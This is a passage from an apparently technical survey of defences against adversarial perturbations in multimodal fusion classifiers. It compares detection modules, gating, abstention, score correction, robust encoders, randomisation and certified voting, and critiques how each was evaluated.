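| Task | No attack | First stream attacked | Second stream attacked | Third stream attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen actions | 66.8% | 73.4% | 88.6% | 84.7% |
| Street scenes | 96.2% | 93.5% | 98.2% | 98.0% |
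| Film reviews | 94.8% | 95.3% | 91.2% | 86.4% |

Detection was most reliable for street scenes, where each stream alone is nearly enough to classify a clip, and least reliable for kitchen scenes, where the streams share less information. When a clip's motion and sound have little in common, frames that are inconsistent with them are hard to detect.

The network also raised a false alarm on a third of the clean kitchen clips, yet clean accuracy rose from 30.2% to 31.4%. A drop of around two points might have been expected, since leaving out a stream lowers accuracy by 4.6 to 8.3 points on this task. The larger fusion network or the extra training may have made up for the loss. A false alarm also does less harm when the detector is unsure and the all-stream branch keeps some weight.

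Karren Yang and colleagues found that comparing the streams' separate predictions was less effective at identifying the attacked modality than using their encoders' features on all three tasks. On the kitchen task, the detection rate for attacked motion was 41.3% with predictions and 88.6% with features. An encoder's features contain much more information than its final scores, including context that may help to expose an attack.

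The best evidence that detection matters comes from replacing the odd-one-out network with random answers. On the kitchen task, this version scored 0.0% under every attack, no better than plain concatenation. On the car task, it scored between 1.1 and 17.9. For these two tasks, several branches aren't enough without a detector to choose between them.

On film reviews, the random version did surprisingly well:

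| Attacked stream | Concatenation | Random answers | Odd-one-out module |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio | 56.9% | 74.5% | 73.2% |
| Video | 51.2% | 61.7% | 69.9% |
| Text | 39.5% | 63.0% | 66.1% |

Using random answers in place of real detection gave slightly better accuracy when the audio was attacked, and most of the improvement when the text was attacked. This is probably because training the fusion layers on attacked features made them more robust even without detection. Detection still helped with attacked video and with clean reviews, where the random version scored 75.4% and the module 82.0%. But the high detection rates on film reviews don't show that detection caused most of the gain there.

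### Clean accuracy and the number of trained parameters

The module improved clean accuracy on kitchen actions and film reviews, but its clean scores on KITTI were lower than those of concatenation. They fell from 93.5 to 90.6 for cars, from 81.5 to 79.9 for pedestrians and from 87.7 to 85.4 for cyclists. Karren Yang and colleagues then trained both models for the same number of epochs and scored them on three splits of the validation data. These are the means and standard deviations:

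| Model | Cars | Pedestrians | Cyclists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the module | 92.8 ± 1.3 | 81.0 ± 4.7 | 84.9 ± 4.7 |
| With the module | 91.3 ± 2.7 | 80.8 ± 5.0 | 86.2 ± 4.5 |

They conclude that the differences are not significant. This is fair, but three splits with such large deviations could not have revealed a loss of one or two points. Much of the variation probably comes from some splits being harder for both models, so the difference between the models on each split would be more informative.

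Karren Yang and colleagues also present the module as cheaper than training a whole network on attacks. How much cheaper depends on the task:

| Task | Fixed encoders | Trained fusion part | Trained share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen actions | 30.8 million | 57.9 million | 65% |
| Street scenes | 201.1 million | 6.8 million | 3.3% |
| Film reviews | 253.4 million | 12.3 million | 4.6% |

The saving is large for the street-scene and film-review models. In the kitchen model, however, the trained part has nearly twice as many parameters as all the encoders combined, so calling it an "add-on" understates its size.

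### Compared with training the whole network on attacks

Film reviews are the only task on which Karren Yang and colleagues compared the module with adversarial training of the whole model:

| Training | Clean | Audio attacked | Video attacked | Text attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 61.2% | 74.4% | 70.3% | 69.9% |
| Module only | 82.0% | 73.2% | 69.9% | 66.1% |

They read this as a gain of more than 20 points on clean reviews for a small loss of robustness. But they don't explain why, in the first row, the model was more accurate under attack than without one. A worst-case attacker is free to change nothing, so true robust accuracy can never be higher than clean accuracy.

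One possible cause is label leaking. The training attack uses the correct label to compute the perturbation, so the perturbation can reveal the label. A model trained mostly on attacked reviews may learn to rely on that clue and do worse without it. It may also have seen too few clean reviews in training. A mix-up between model versions or a mistake in the table could also explain the result.

Whatever the cause, the published figures for the whole network overstate its robustness. If its accuracy on unchanged inputs is really 61.2%, its accuracy against a worst-case attacker can't be higher than that for any stream, because the attacker could simply leave the input unchanged. The module's lowest measured score was 66.1%. Stronger attacks might lower that too, but these numbers give no good reason to think that adversarially training the whole network made it more robust than the module.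 A proper comparison would require training the whole network on a mixture of clean and attacked reviews.

### Stronger attacks on the module

The white-box attacks passed one basic check by doing more damage than the transferred ones, as they should, since a white-box attacker knows more. But they raised only the classification loss and had no separate goal of fooling the odd-one-out network. This matters because the network can shift nearly all the weight to the branch without images. The output then hardly depends on the images, so the gradient almost vanishes and PGD may stall.

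A more capable attacker could search only among perturbations that the detector classifies as clean and choose the most harmful one. Another approach would be to make the detector flag a clean stream as attacked. These attacks would also need more than ten steps and several random starts. Tramèr and colleagues broke many defences that had undergone similar tests, so it makes sense to treat 16.8% as an upper limit on the module's accuracy with attacked frames.

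### Two streams, or several under attack

Karren Yang and colleagues limit their claims to cases where one of at least three streams is attacked. With only two streams, comparing them can show that they disagree but not which one was attacked. A detector might still recognise the attacked stream if its features look unnatural, but it would then rely on traces of the attack rather than on the other stream, and an adaptive attacker can try to remove those traces.

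An earlier detector, from *Detecting Adversarial Attacks On Audiovisual Speech Recognition* (2019), measures how well the sound matches the video in time and treats a low match as a sign of attack, but it does not try to identify which of the two was altered. For cars with a camera and radar, Zhou recommends estimating each sensor's reliability separately as well as checking whether the two agree.

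Attacks on several streams at once cause two further problems. First, the module would need $2^k - 1$ branches instead of $k+1$ to handle every combination of attacked streams that leaves at least one clean. That is 7 instead of 4 for three streams, and 31 instead of 6 for five. Second, and more fundamentally, if an attacker makes both the images and the audio indicate "cut", a module that follows the majority would exclude the clean transcript, which is the only correct evidence.

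Khan and Hasan (2026), in *Cross-Modal Phantom*, simulated an attack of this kind on a self-driving car. They pasted a picture of a car or pedestrian into the camera image and added a matching cluster of laser points at the same place. The detector reported the false object in 342 of 400 scenes (85.5%). This shows that an attacker can supply consistent false data, but it gives little evidence of how much the consistency helped, because they did not test the laser points without the picture or include a defence that checks for agreement. They also edited the data directly, whereas a real attacker would have to fool both sensors within the same fraction of a second.

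A consistency check would catch some joint attacks. The audio-visual attack by Zhang and colleagues deliberately makes the two streams' features less alike, which would probably make it easier to detect. An attacker who knows about the check would make the features more alike instead.

### Weighting streams by confidence

A simpler gate would give more weight to the more confident stream, but a stream can be confident and wrong. *When One Modality Sabotages the Others* (2025) uses the term "modality sabotage" for a confident error in one modality that changes the fused answer, and counts such cases in emotion recognition.

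Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, tested confidence weighting on three tasks, each with two input streams and two labels. They predicted the popularity of Reddit posts about the climate from the text and data about the author and community. They also classified messages from a Kyiv news channel as expressing distress or support, using the text and behavioural data, and judged the sentiment of film reviews from language and from combined sound and video. They simulated the failure of one stream by rescaling and shifting its features and adding noise, rather than by using an adversarial attack.

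If stream $m$ gives the first label a probability $p_m$, its confidence weight is the larger of $p_m$ and $1-p_m$. Confidence weighting had exactly the same error rate as plain averaging in every test. With two streams and two labels, the two rules always choose the same label, because averaging already follows the stream whose probability is further from 50%, and confidence weighting only strengthens that preference. With probabilities of 90% and 20%, for example, averaging gives 55% and confidence weighting gives about 57%. Shakhovska and colleagues attribute the equal error rates to a failed stream staying confident, but the rules would choose the same label even if the failed stream lost confidence.

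The rise in error is therefore better evidence about confidence than the identical error rates, which do not indicate it. If the failed stream had become unsure, the average would have followed the working stream and been nearly as accurate. But when the text failed on Reddit, the error rate was 45.0%, compared with 29.4% for the better single stream, so the failed stream must often have been the more confident of the two.

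### Weighting streams by how unusual their data are

Shakhovska and colleagues propose competence gating instead. It multiplies each confidence weight by $\exp(-\beta \cdot \text{excess}_m)$, where $\beta$ sets how harsh the penalty is. To measure the excess, they train a separate classifier to tell a stream's current data from reference data. The easier this is, beyond what is normal for that stream, the less the stream counts. No labels are necessary. These are the error rates, so lower is better:

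| Task | Condition | Averaging or confidence | Competence | Best single stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | Clean | 22.7% | 25.4% | 23.4% |
| Reddit | Text fails | 45.0% | 30.9% | 29.4% |
| Reddit | Author data fail | 33.0% | 24.0% | 23.4% |
| Kyiv channel | Clean | 23.3% | 22.7% | 22.1% |
| Kyiv channel | Text fails | 48.0% | 48.2% | 34.5% |
| Kyiv channel | Behavioural data fail | 29.3% | 23.0% | 22.1% |
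| Film reviews | Clean | 33.1% | 33.3% | 33.4% |
| Film reviews | Language fails | 51.1% | 43.1% | 43.1% |
| Film reviews | Sound and video fail | 32.0% | 32.2% | 33.4% |

Competence gating cut the error substantially in four of the six failures. According to the paper's main text, gating does no harm on clean data, but on Reddit it raised the error from 22.7% to 25.4%.

The gate did not help when the text failed on the Kyiv channel. Shakhovska and colleagues attribute this to a weak backup stream whose data were also changing, and recommend that the system abstain. But the backup stream alone would have had an error rate of 34.5%, well below the gated model's 48.2%. Because the gate penalises any unusual data, it may have penalised a stream that had changed but was still useful.

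The method is unlikely to work against small perturbations as it stands. The gate needs many examples to distinguish current data from reference data, so it can detect a sensor that has failed for hours but not a single altered clip. Even if an attack persists, small perturbations may barely change the overall distribution of the data.

Learned weights can also respond badly to faults absent from training. In the medical tests of *Reliability-Aware Probabilistic Fusion for Multimodal Learning with Incomplete Evidence* (2026), the weight on laboratory results fell sharply, as it should, when those results were corrupted in a new way, but severe corruption of heart recordings led to a failure.

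### Abstaining when two models disagree

A system can refuse to answer instead of choosing between conflicting answers. *Robust image classification with multi-modal large language models* (Villani, Maljkovic and colleagues, 2025) presents Multi-Shield, a defence that does this for images. An ordinary classifier labels the picture. CLIP, which has an image encoder and a text encoder, compares the same picture with a phrase for each label, such as "Picture of a parrot", and picks the closest. If the two choices differ, Multi-Shield abstains.

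The text in Multi-Shield is a fixed list of labels, so the image is the only input stream. An attacker who alters the image can affect both models, and neither has clean evidence to use instead. Multi-Shield therefore tests abstaining when the models disagree, not fusion with a clean stream.

Villani and colleagues count an abstention under attack as a success, so their robust accuracy is the share of correct answers plus the share of abstentions. Subtracting the share of abstentions from robust accuracy gives the share of correct answers. All attacks used AutoAttack with a budget of 8/255. The ordinary attack targeted only the classifier, while the adaptive attack tried to make both models agree on a wrong label.

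| Classifier | Clean accuracy, alone / with Multi-Shield | Ordinary attack, correct / abstains | Adaptive attack, correct / abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 94.8% / 92.7% | 0.0% / 91.8% | 20.0% / 0.4% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | 88.7% / 87.0% | 66.1% / 27.2% | 68.8% / 0.8% |
| ImageNet, adversarially trained | 70.9% / 63.8% | 10.0% / 78.7% | 13.0% / 4.4% |
| Food-101, ordinary | 80.3% / 77.3% | 0.0% / 97.7% | 48.2% / 26.2% |

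For the ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, the reported robust accuracy of 91.8% consists entirely of abstentions. Abstaining is much better than answering wrongly if a person can check the pictures. But an attacker who only wants to stop the system from working still succeeds, and a self-driving car has to determine whether there is a pedestrian ahead.

The adaptive attack removed most of the protection on CIFAR-10. The ordinary classifier gave a wrong answer to 79.6% of the attacked pictures with Multi-Shield, which hardly ever abstained, and to all of them without it. For the adversarially trained classifier, Multi-Shield raised robust accuracy modestly, from 66.8% to 69.6%, but lowered clean accuracy by 1.7 points. Deep Neural Rejection, an older detector that Villani and colleagues tested for comparison, fell from 96.1% to zero against an attack adapted to it.

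Abstaining on disagreement would be more reliable with two separate streams. If an attacker can alter the images but not the sound, and the sound alone gives the right label, the attack can cause an abstention but not a wrong answer. However, the streams often disagree on clean data too. On Tian and Xu's instrument videos, the soundtrack alone gave the right label for 59.6% of clips, so two separate classifiers could agree on the right label for at most that share. The fused model labelled 88.5% correctly, so requiring agreement would lower clean accuracy by at least 28.9 percentage points.

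## Other add-on modules and their cost in clean accuracy

Defences commonly make a classifier less accurate on inputs that nobody has attacked, and requiring two streams to agree is an extreme case of this. Adversarial training of a whole network usually lowers clean accuracy by several percentage points. Designers of add-on modules hope to avoid most of this loss by leaving the encoders unchanged.

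### Why robustness can cost clean accuracy

The most informative cue in an input may also be the easiest for an attacker to change. Suppose the kitchen classifier chooses between "wash" and "cut" from two cues in the images. The outline of the object in the person's hand indicates the right label in 85% of clips, and no perturbation within the budget can change it. A faint texture indicates the right label in 95% of clips, but an attacker can always reverse it. A classifier that follows the texture has 95% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy, while one that follows the outline has 85% of both. Ordinary training favours the texture, but adversarial training favours the outline and so lowers clean accuracy by ten points.

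Not every task has this conflict. If every clip of washing differs from every clip of cutting by more than twice the budget, no attacked clip of one kind can coincide with an attacked clip of the other. There is then a classifier that labels all of them correctly, with or without an attack. It is harder to find than an ordinary classifier because the model has to fit each training example and the inputs around it, which may require more data and parameters.

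Fusion adds a further cost, since relying less on an easily attacked stream also gives up some of its private information.

### What a frozen encoder can and cannot provide

An add-on module hardly lowers clean accuracy if it leaves the frozen encoders' clean features nearly unchanged. Because the encoders are frozen, they can still serve other tasks.

The main objection is that the module receives only what the encoder passes on. Let $g$ be the encoder, $x+\delta$ an attacked clip of washing and $x'$ a clean clip of cutting. If $g(x+\delta) = g(x')$, then every module $h$ gives

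$$h(g(x+\delta)) = h(g(x')),$$

and one of the two answers is wrong. More training of $h$ cannot help. If the features are merely close together, a module can still separate them, but only by reacting strongly to small differences, which makes the module itself easy to attack.

This objection applies only partly to the odd-one-out module because the other encoders supply it with clean features, which a module that handles one modality at a time doesn't receive.

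### Correcting the scores without training

Gao, Ren and colleagues (2022), in *Training-Free Robust Multimodal Learning via Sample-Wise Jacobian Regularization*, proposed an early add-on for late fusion that needs no training of its own. It starts from two separately trained networks and adds their scores, $z_1$ and $z_2$, after multiplying those of the suspect stream by a correction matrix $C$:

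$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(C z_1 + z_2 - \ln f),$$

where $f$ contains the labels' frequencies in the training data. For each input, the method chooses the $C$ that minimises

$$(1-\gamma)\,\|J C V_1\|^2 + \gamma\,\|C - I\|^2.$$

Here $V_1$ is the last weight matrix of the suspect network, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\|\cdot\|^2$ is the sum of squared entries. $J = \mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^T$ is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the probabilities with respect to the summed scores. The first term makes the prediction less responsive to the suspect features, and the second keeps the correction small. Gao and colleagues compute $J$ from the uncorrected prediction, which turns the problem into a linear equation. Solving it takes about as much computation as inverting a matrix with one row per label.

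Suppose attacked audio favours "cut" by 3 and clean images favour "wash" by 2. Adding the scores gives "cut". If the correction halves the audio's margin to 1.5, "wash" wins. With audio alone, halving the margin would leave the label unchanged, and Gao and colleagues prove that their correction never changes the label for a single modality with two labels. The correction can also lower accuracy on clean inputs. If the audio is clean and right but the images are wrong, halving the audio's margin makes the combined prediction wrong.

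The table gives accuracy without and with the correction, for ordinarily trained networks:

| Data and attacked stream | Clean | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| AV-MNIST digits, audio | 93.6% / 94.7% | 89.9% / 92.2% | 92.7% / 94.1% |
| AV-MNIST digits, images | 93.6% / 91.3% | 83.1% / 85.4% | 79.9% / 83.3% |
| RAVDESS emotions, audio | 89.9% / 89.9% | 56.9% / 59.4% | 63.3% / 68.1% |
| VGGSound events, video | 58.5% / 60.1% | 35.3% / 39.7% | 26.0% / 28.5% |

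Correcting the audio scores on the digits raised clean accuracy, while correcting the image scores lowered it by 2.3 points. Gao and colleagues suspect that some difference between the modalities themselves explains this, but leave the question open. The audio network was more accurate than the image network (83.9% against 73.4%), but its recordings contained added background noise, so reducing its influence may have removed some errors.

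On the digits, adversarial training of the image network worked better than the correction. Plain fusion with that network had 93.9% accuracy on clean data and 88.4% under PGD, so it gained robustness without losing clean accuracy. Adding the correction lowered these figures to 90.8% and 87.6%. On audio, however, the ordinary networks with the correction beat plain fusion with an adversarially trained audio network, both on clean data and under PGD.

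These tests make the defender's task easier than it would be in practice. Gao and colleagues applied the correction only to the stream they had perturbed, so the defence did not have to identify the attacked stream, whereas the odd-one-out network must. Some attacks were also weak. On the digits, PGD lowered the audio network's accuracy only from 83.9% to 77.8%. For VGGSound, they describe the audio as clean, yet the audio-only accuracy in the same table falls from 54.4% to 19.9% under PGD, so it is unclear what that test attacked.

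The paper's main text does not describe an attack computed through the correction, but the formula for $J$ suggests how one could work. With two labels at 50% each, every entry of $J$ has size 0.25. At 99% and 1%, the entries have size 0.0099 and the first term is about 640 times smaller, which makes the correction much weaker. An adaptive attacker would therefore try to make the fused prediction confidently wrong.

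### Trained heads on frozen shared encoders

More recent add-ons target large pretrained encoders that map many kinds of input into one feature space. One such encoder, UniBind, accepts images, video, point clouds, thermal images, audio and the output of event cameras, which record changes in brightness. It picks the label whose fixed centre in the feature space is closest in direction to the input's features.

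In *Adversarial Robustness for Unified Multi-Modal Encoders via Efficient Calibration*, Liao, Ren and colleagues (2025) inserted a small network, called a projection head, between each UniBind encoder and the centres. They first trained the head to reproduce the encoder's clean features, then trained it on inputs attacked with a budget of 8/255. The encoders and centres stayed frozen, so training changed less than 1% of the parameters. Most heads took under three hours to train on one graphics card.

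They compared several training losses. Cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, pulls attacked features towards the right label's centre. A contrastive loss pulls clean and attacked features of the same label together and pushes other labels away. The table gives clean accuracy and then accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255:

| Input | UniBind | Head, cross-entropy | Head, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|
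| Images (ImageNet) | 82.9% / 0.3% | 63.8% / 4.7% | 82.75% / 5.25% |
| Video (UCF-101) | 74.3% / 12.5% | 51.1% / 48.7% | 73.4% / 30.2% |
| Point clouds | 71.8% / 0.0% | 31.0% / 61.5% | 49.6% / 34.8% |
| Thermal images | 72.9% / 0.2% | 74.5% / 98.6% | 83.5% / 17.6% |
| Audio | 70.6% / 1.5% | 40.1% / 48.3% | 63.5% / 15.1% |

The contrastive loss mostly preserved clean accuracy but produced smaller gains under attack. Similarly, a variant of the cross-entropy head with even fewer trained parameters kept clean accuracy on audio at 70.5% but reached only 2.3% under attack.

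Some of the cross-entropy results cannot be true robust accuracies. On point clouds, accuracy rose from 31.0% without an attack to 53.4%, 60.0% and 61.5% as the attack budget grew from 2/255 to 8/255. True robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, which is 31.0% here. It also cannot rise with the budget, because an attacker with a larger budget can still use the smaller perturbations.

The most likely explanation is that the attack did not account for the head. Liao and colleagues define an adversarial example using only the encoder and the centres, and such an attack can leave a pattern that the head learns to recognise. The thermal images have only two labels, and UniBind classified 0.2% of the attacked ones correctly. Reversing its answers would therefore give 99.8% accuracy on the same images, slightly more than the head's 98.6%. An adaptive attacker would compute the perturbation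 through the head, and the pattern would no longer reveal the label.

The ImageNet results support the objection to frozen encoders. Even though the attack probably didn't target the head, training the head with either loss recovered no more than about 5% accuracy. UniBind's fall to 0.3% means that nearly every attacked picture ended up closer to a wrong centre than to the right one, although Liao and colleagues argue that attacked features stay close to the clean ones in meaning. They acknowledge that a frozen encoder may not be enough if the attack corrupts its features badly. Each head works on a single modality, so these experiments involve no fusion and no clean stream that could help.

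### Fragile and robust encoders in a language model

*Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (June 2026) gives clearer evidence on what a frozen encoder must provide. Malik, Naseer and Khan worked with LLaVA, a projection-based model that normally uses CLIP's image encoder. They attacked only the image, not the written instruction or question, using a white-box attack on the whole model.

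The table gives average scores on clean images and under the strongest attack tested, at 8/255. It covers two captioning and four question-answering datasets, with 500 images from each. The captioning score, CIDEr, measures agreement with human-written captions and can exceed 100.

| Image encoder | Captions | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 100.3 / 1.1 | 54.6% / 0.0% |
| Ordinary CLIP, later layers adversarially trained | 54.8 / about 0 | 36.6% / about 0% |
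| FARE | 87.6 / 13.0 | 48.5% / 14.2% |
| Sim-CLIP | 85.6 / 11.2 | 46.4% / 13.1% |
| ViT-B/16, adversarially trained on ImageNet | 54.3 / 7.3 | 36.6% / 10.1% |
| AdvXL-G | 85.7 / 34.4 | 45.8% / 22.4% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 96.1 / 41.6 | 51.9% / 25.9% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L, later layers adversarially trained | 92.1 / 43.5 | 49.4% / 30.2% |

FARE and Sim-CLIP are adversarially trained versions of CLIP whose features stay close to the original ones, so they can replace CLIP in an existing model. Malik and colleagues argue that keeping the features close limits robustness. AdvXLCLIP-L doesn't have this constraint, and its developers trained it from the start on attacked images with captions from the web. Malik and colleagues then trained LLaVA to use its features. Under attack, it scored 28.5 points higher than FARE on captioning and 11.7 points higher on question answering. It also did better on clean images.

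The study presents this as a comparison between plug-in encoders and end-to-end training, but the encoders also differ in training data size and training method. Malik and colleagues attribute most of the gain to adversarial pretraining on images and text. A larger encoder of the same kind almost eliminated the loss in clean performance on captions, averaging 100.0 against CLIP's 100.3, and still scored 44.2 under attack. This supports the idea that part of the trade-off comes from limited data and model size.

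Adversarial training of the layers after ordinary CLIP nearly halved the clean captioning score and did not make the model robust. The same training after the robust encoder raised accuracy on attacked questions by 4.3 points and the captioning score by 1.9, but these gains are small for a test on 500 images per dataset. The training worked best with the robust encoder frozen. When Malik and colleagues also updated the encoder, the captioning score under attack fell from 43.5 to 35.1. Freezing the encoder can therefore help, provided it already keeps the information under attack.

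They also developed a way to predict, with little compute, which encoders would suit a language model. They fitted a linear map from each robust encoder's features to CLIP's, then tested how well the mapped features classified attacked images using CLIP's text features. Encoders adversarially pretrained on large sets of image-text pairs did well, while those adversarially trained only on ImageNet did much worse. Results in LLaVA followed the same pattern. AdvXLCLIP-L also did better than CLIP and FARE in OpenFlamingo, which combines images and text through cross-attention.

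These results apply only partly to multimodal classifiers. Captioning and question answering allow many outputs, whereas a classifier chooses from a fixed list, so a drop in a captioning score does not measure the share of labels that would change. The clean text also offers little help, because a question such as "What colour is the bus?" does not reveal the colour.

Malik and colleagues also consider models with several vision encoders. These all process the same modality, so, as with Multi-Shield, none supplies clean evidence when an attacker alters the image. The reasoning behind the late-fusion bound suggests that the least robust encoder will limit such an ensemble. Suppose two encoders each have a margin of 2, their sensitivities are 8 and 1, and the model adds their margins. Alone, their safe radii are 0.25 and 2. Together, they have a margin of 4 and a sensitivity of up to 9, so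 the safe radius is about 0.44, well below the robust encoder's radius of 2.

### Random noise as a defence

Malik and colleagues also tried a simpler add-on for ordinary CLIP, adding random noise to the image before LLaVA processes it. This raised scores under attack from near zero to about the level of the robust models and hardly affected clean performance. An attacker can respond with expectation over transformation, which averages the gradient over many random draws of the noise to find a perturbation that works on most of them. The defence still helped against that attack, but Malik and colleagues say the improvement does not extend to fully white-box adaptive attackers.

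*Effective and Robust Multimodal Medical Image Analysis* (Dhar, Zaidi and Haghighat, 2026) introduces Robust-MAIL, a network for medical images that also relies on randomness. The underlying network, MAIL, has one branch per modality and uses attention to combine their information. Robust-MAIL replaces some of MAIL's learned image filters with random ones and multiplies the attention maps by partly random noise. It draws new random values after the attacker has computed the perturbation. Dhar and colleagues trained the whole network on attacked images, so the encoders were not frozen.

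Under a PGD attack with a budget of 4/255, Robust-MAIL was 65.6% accurate on photographs of skin lesions and 90.5% on chest X-rays for tuberculosis. Without any of the defence's components, accuracy was 0% and 2.6%. Attention noise alone raised it to 48.3% and 73.4%, which was much of the gain. Accuracy was lower on other datasets, such as 54.3% on mammograms with only two possible labels. Robust-MAIL beat six other defences on all six datasets tested, by 1.9 to 4.8 points under PGD.

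The attacks were not properly adaptive. Dhar and colleagues do not describe averaging the gradient over random draws, which is the obvious way to attack this defence. Their PGD steps were 10/255 long, more than twice the budget, so each step with a non-zero gradient pushed a pixel to one end of its permitted range. Smaller steps could have found better perturbations in between. They also ran AutoAttack, but on a different network, ResNet101, and transferred the resulting images. These did less damage than PGD in every case, so this was not the strong white-box test that AutoAttack usually is.

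Robust-MAIL's effect on clean accuracy is unknown because Dhar and colleagues report its accuracy only under attack. MAIL was 99.4% accurate on clean images of skin lesions and 99.3% on clean X-rays. Each dataset in the attack tests contains only one kind of image, so the tests don't show whether a clean scan could correct an attacked one of the same patient.

### Missing inputs are a different test

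Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Plug, Play, and Fortify*, use "robust" to mean robust to missing modalities. Their module, MWAM, changes how much each modality influences training. It splits each input image into small patches and divides the strength of the slow changes in brightness by that of the fine detail. Modalities with a high ratio tend to dominate training, so the module gives them less weight. If $T$ is a modality's ratio divided by the average over all modalities, its weight is

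$$K = 1.5 - \frac{1}{1+e^{-6(T-0.7)}}.$$

On CASIA-SURF, a set of colour, depth and infrared images for detecting fake faces, the reported ratios give weights of about 1.48 for colour, 1.47 for infrared and 0.50 for depth. MWAM raised a standard model's accuracy from 83.9% to 92.1% when only colour was available, and from 97.4% to 98.9% with all three modalities. The basic module adds no parameters, but this version used small extra classifiers during training. Adding MWAM to a stronger model lowered its accuracy on complete inputs from 99.1% to 98.7%.

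Lu and colleagues report these gains for missing inputs, without adversarial attacks, and improving one kind of robustness can reduce the other. Suppose depth adds 4 to the correct label's margin and colour adds 1. Rebalancing the weights so that each adds 2.5 helps when depth is missing, because the remaining margin is 2.5 instead of 1. But colour now has 2.5 times as much weight, so an attack on colour that used to lower the margin by 4 lowers it by 10, which makes the total of 5 negative. An attack on depth does less harm than before, so the overall effect depends on which modality is more sensitive. Zequn Yang and colleagues found that balancing methods lowered accuracy under PGD in their UCF101 tests.

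### Comparing the methods

The next table puts these methods beside the odd-one-out module and VARMAT. Changes are in points of each test's own score.

| Method and test | Clean change | Gain under attack | Parameters trained | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd-one-out, kitchen actions, frames attacked | +1.2 | +16.8 | 65% | PGD on the full model |
| Odd-one-out, cars, colour attacked | −2.9 | +70.8 | 3.3% | PGD on the full model |
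| VARMAT with FGSM-RS, CMU-MOSEI | +0.3 | +12.7 | Whole model | PGD on features |
| Jacobian regularisation, digits, images attacked | −2.3 | +3.4 | None | PGD, not shown to include the correction |
| Projection head, contrastive, ImageNet | −0.15 | +4.95 | Under 1% | AutoAttack, apparently ignoring the head |
| Robust-MAIL, skin lesions | Not reported | +65.6 | Whole network | PGD without averaging over random draws |
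| MWAM, face images | +1.5 | Not tested | Whole host model and small extra heads | None |
| AdvXLCLIP-L with adversarial training, questions | −5.1 | +30.2 | Projection and part of the language model, after pretraining the encoder | White-box attack on the full model |

No two methods were tested on the same combination of dataset, attack and starting model, so readers cannot rank them from the table. For example, VARMAT's gain is over a model that already had adversarial training, while most of the other methods start from an undefended model. The two odd-one-out rows use the same method and kind of attack, but one reports accuracy and the other average precision, so they are only roughly comparable.

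Fair comparisons are possible within some of the studies. Karren Yang and colleagues attacked gating and the odd-one-out module in the same way, and Malik and colleagues tested all their encoders in LLaVA with the same attack. The gains for the projection heads and Robust-MAIL are the least certain, because an attack designed to defeat these defences could remove much of the gain.

### When a clean loss is worth paying

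Whether a clean loss is acceptable depends on how often attacks occur. Suppose a module lowers clean accuracy from 90% to 88% and raises accuracy under attack from 10% to 60%. If a fraction $q$ of inputs is attacked, the clean loss is $c = 2$ points and the gain under attack is $r = 50$ points, the module reduces the total number of errors when

$$q\,r > (1-q)\,c, \qquad\text{or}\qquad q > \frac{c}{c+r}.$$

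The threshold is 2/52, or about 3.8%, so at least one input in 26 would have to be attacked for the module to break even. If an adaptive attack cuts the gain from 50 points to 5, the threshold rises to 2/7, or about 29%. Overestimating the gain can therefore make a module that lowers overall accuracy look worthwhile.

The same formula, applied to the measured results, shows that replacing CLIP with the robust encoder and adding adversarial training reduces LLaVA's wrong answers if more than about 14% of questions come with an attacked image. The threshold is about 36% for the adversarial training step alone, which lowered accuracy by 2.4 points on clean questions and raised it by 4.3 under attack, and about 40% for Jacobian regularisation of the digits' image scores.

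These thresholds treat all errors as equally harmful. If an error caused by an attack does $k$ times as much harm as an ordinary one, the threshold becomes $c/(c+kr)$. With $k = 100$ in the invented example, it falls to 0.04%, or one input in 2,501. A self-driving car might justify a loss of clean accuracy even when attacks are this rare, though its ordinary errors can be just as dangerous, which would bring $k$ back towards 1. A program that sorts holiday videos would have much less reason to accept the loss.

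## Provable guarantees for fused models

A defence's measured gain may shrink under a stronger attack than those tested. A certificate removes this uncertainty for a given input by proving that no perturbation within a stated budget can change the predicted label. Suppose a classifier labels 60 of 100 clips correctly under a PGD attack, and certificates for the same budget cover 35 of those 60. Its robust accuracy on the 100 clips is then between 35% and 60%. Better proofs can raise the lower figure, called certified accuracy, and stronger attacks can lower the upper one.

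The late-fusion bound is also a certificate, but only if its sensitivities are true maxima. For large encoders, researchers usually have only estimates of these maxima. To certify fused models, they usually avoid this problem by treating the whole classifier as a black box. They run it on many randomised copies of an input and calculate how far an attack could shift the results.

### One budget per modality

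A single budget for the whole input treats very different changes as equal. A 3.6-second clip might contain 108 video frames and 79,380 sound samples, so a budget of ten altered elements would let an attacker replace 9% of the video or 0.01% of the sound. A useful certificate therefore sets a separate budget for each modality and holds even when the attacker uses all of these budgets at once.

Certifying a fused model against attacks on each modality separately does not certify it against attacks on both at once. Suppose a clip has a margin of 3, and an attack on either the images or the transcript can lower it by at most 2. The prediction holds if only one modality is attacked, but an attack on both can lower the margin to −1 and change the prediction.

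### Voting on small samples

Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *MMCert*, get a joint guarantee by showing the classifier only a small part of each modality at a time:

1. Divide each modality into elements, such as pixels, video frames or sound samples. Modality $i$ has $n_i$ of them.
2. Pick $k_i$ elements at random from each modality and blank out the rest.
3. Classify what remains with the fused model.
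4. Repeat this $N$ times and output the label with the most votes.

If the attacker alters $r_i$ elements of modality $i$, only samples that contain an altered element can change their vote. The probability that a sample contains none is

$$\rho = \prod_i \binom{n_i-r_i}{k_i} \Big/ \binom{n_i}{k_i}.$$

At worst, the affected samples all used to vote for the winning label $A$ and now vote for the runner-up $B$. $A$ then loses up to $1-\rho$ of the votes and $B$ gains as much. Apart from a tiny rounding correction, the label cannot change if

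$$p_A - p_B > 2(1-\rho),$$

where $p_A$ is a lower bound on the probability that a random sample gets label $A$, and $p_B$ is an upper bound for $B$. Both bounds come from the $N$ votes, so there is a small chance that they are wrong. Wang and colleagues set it at 0.1%.

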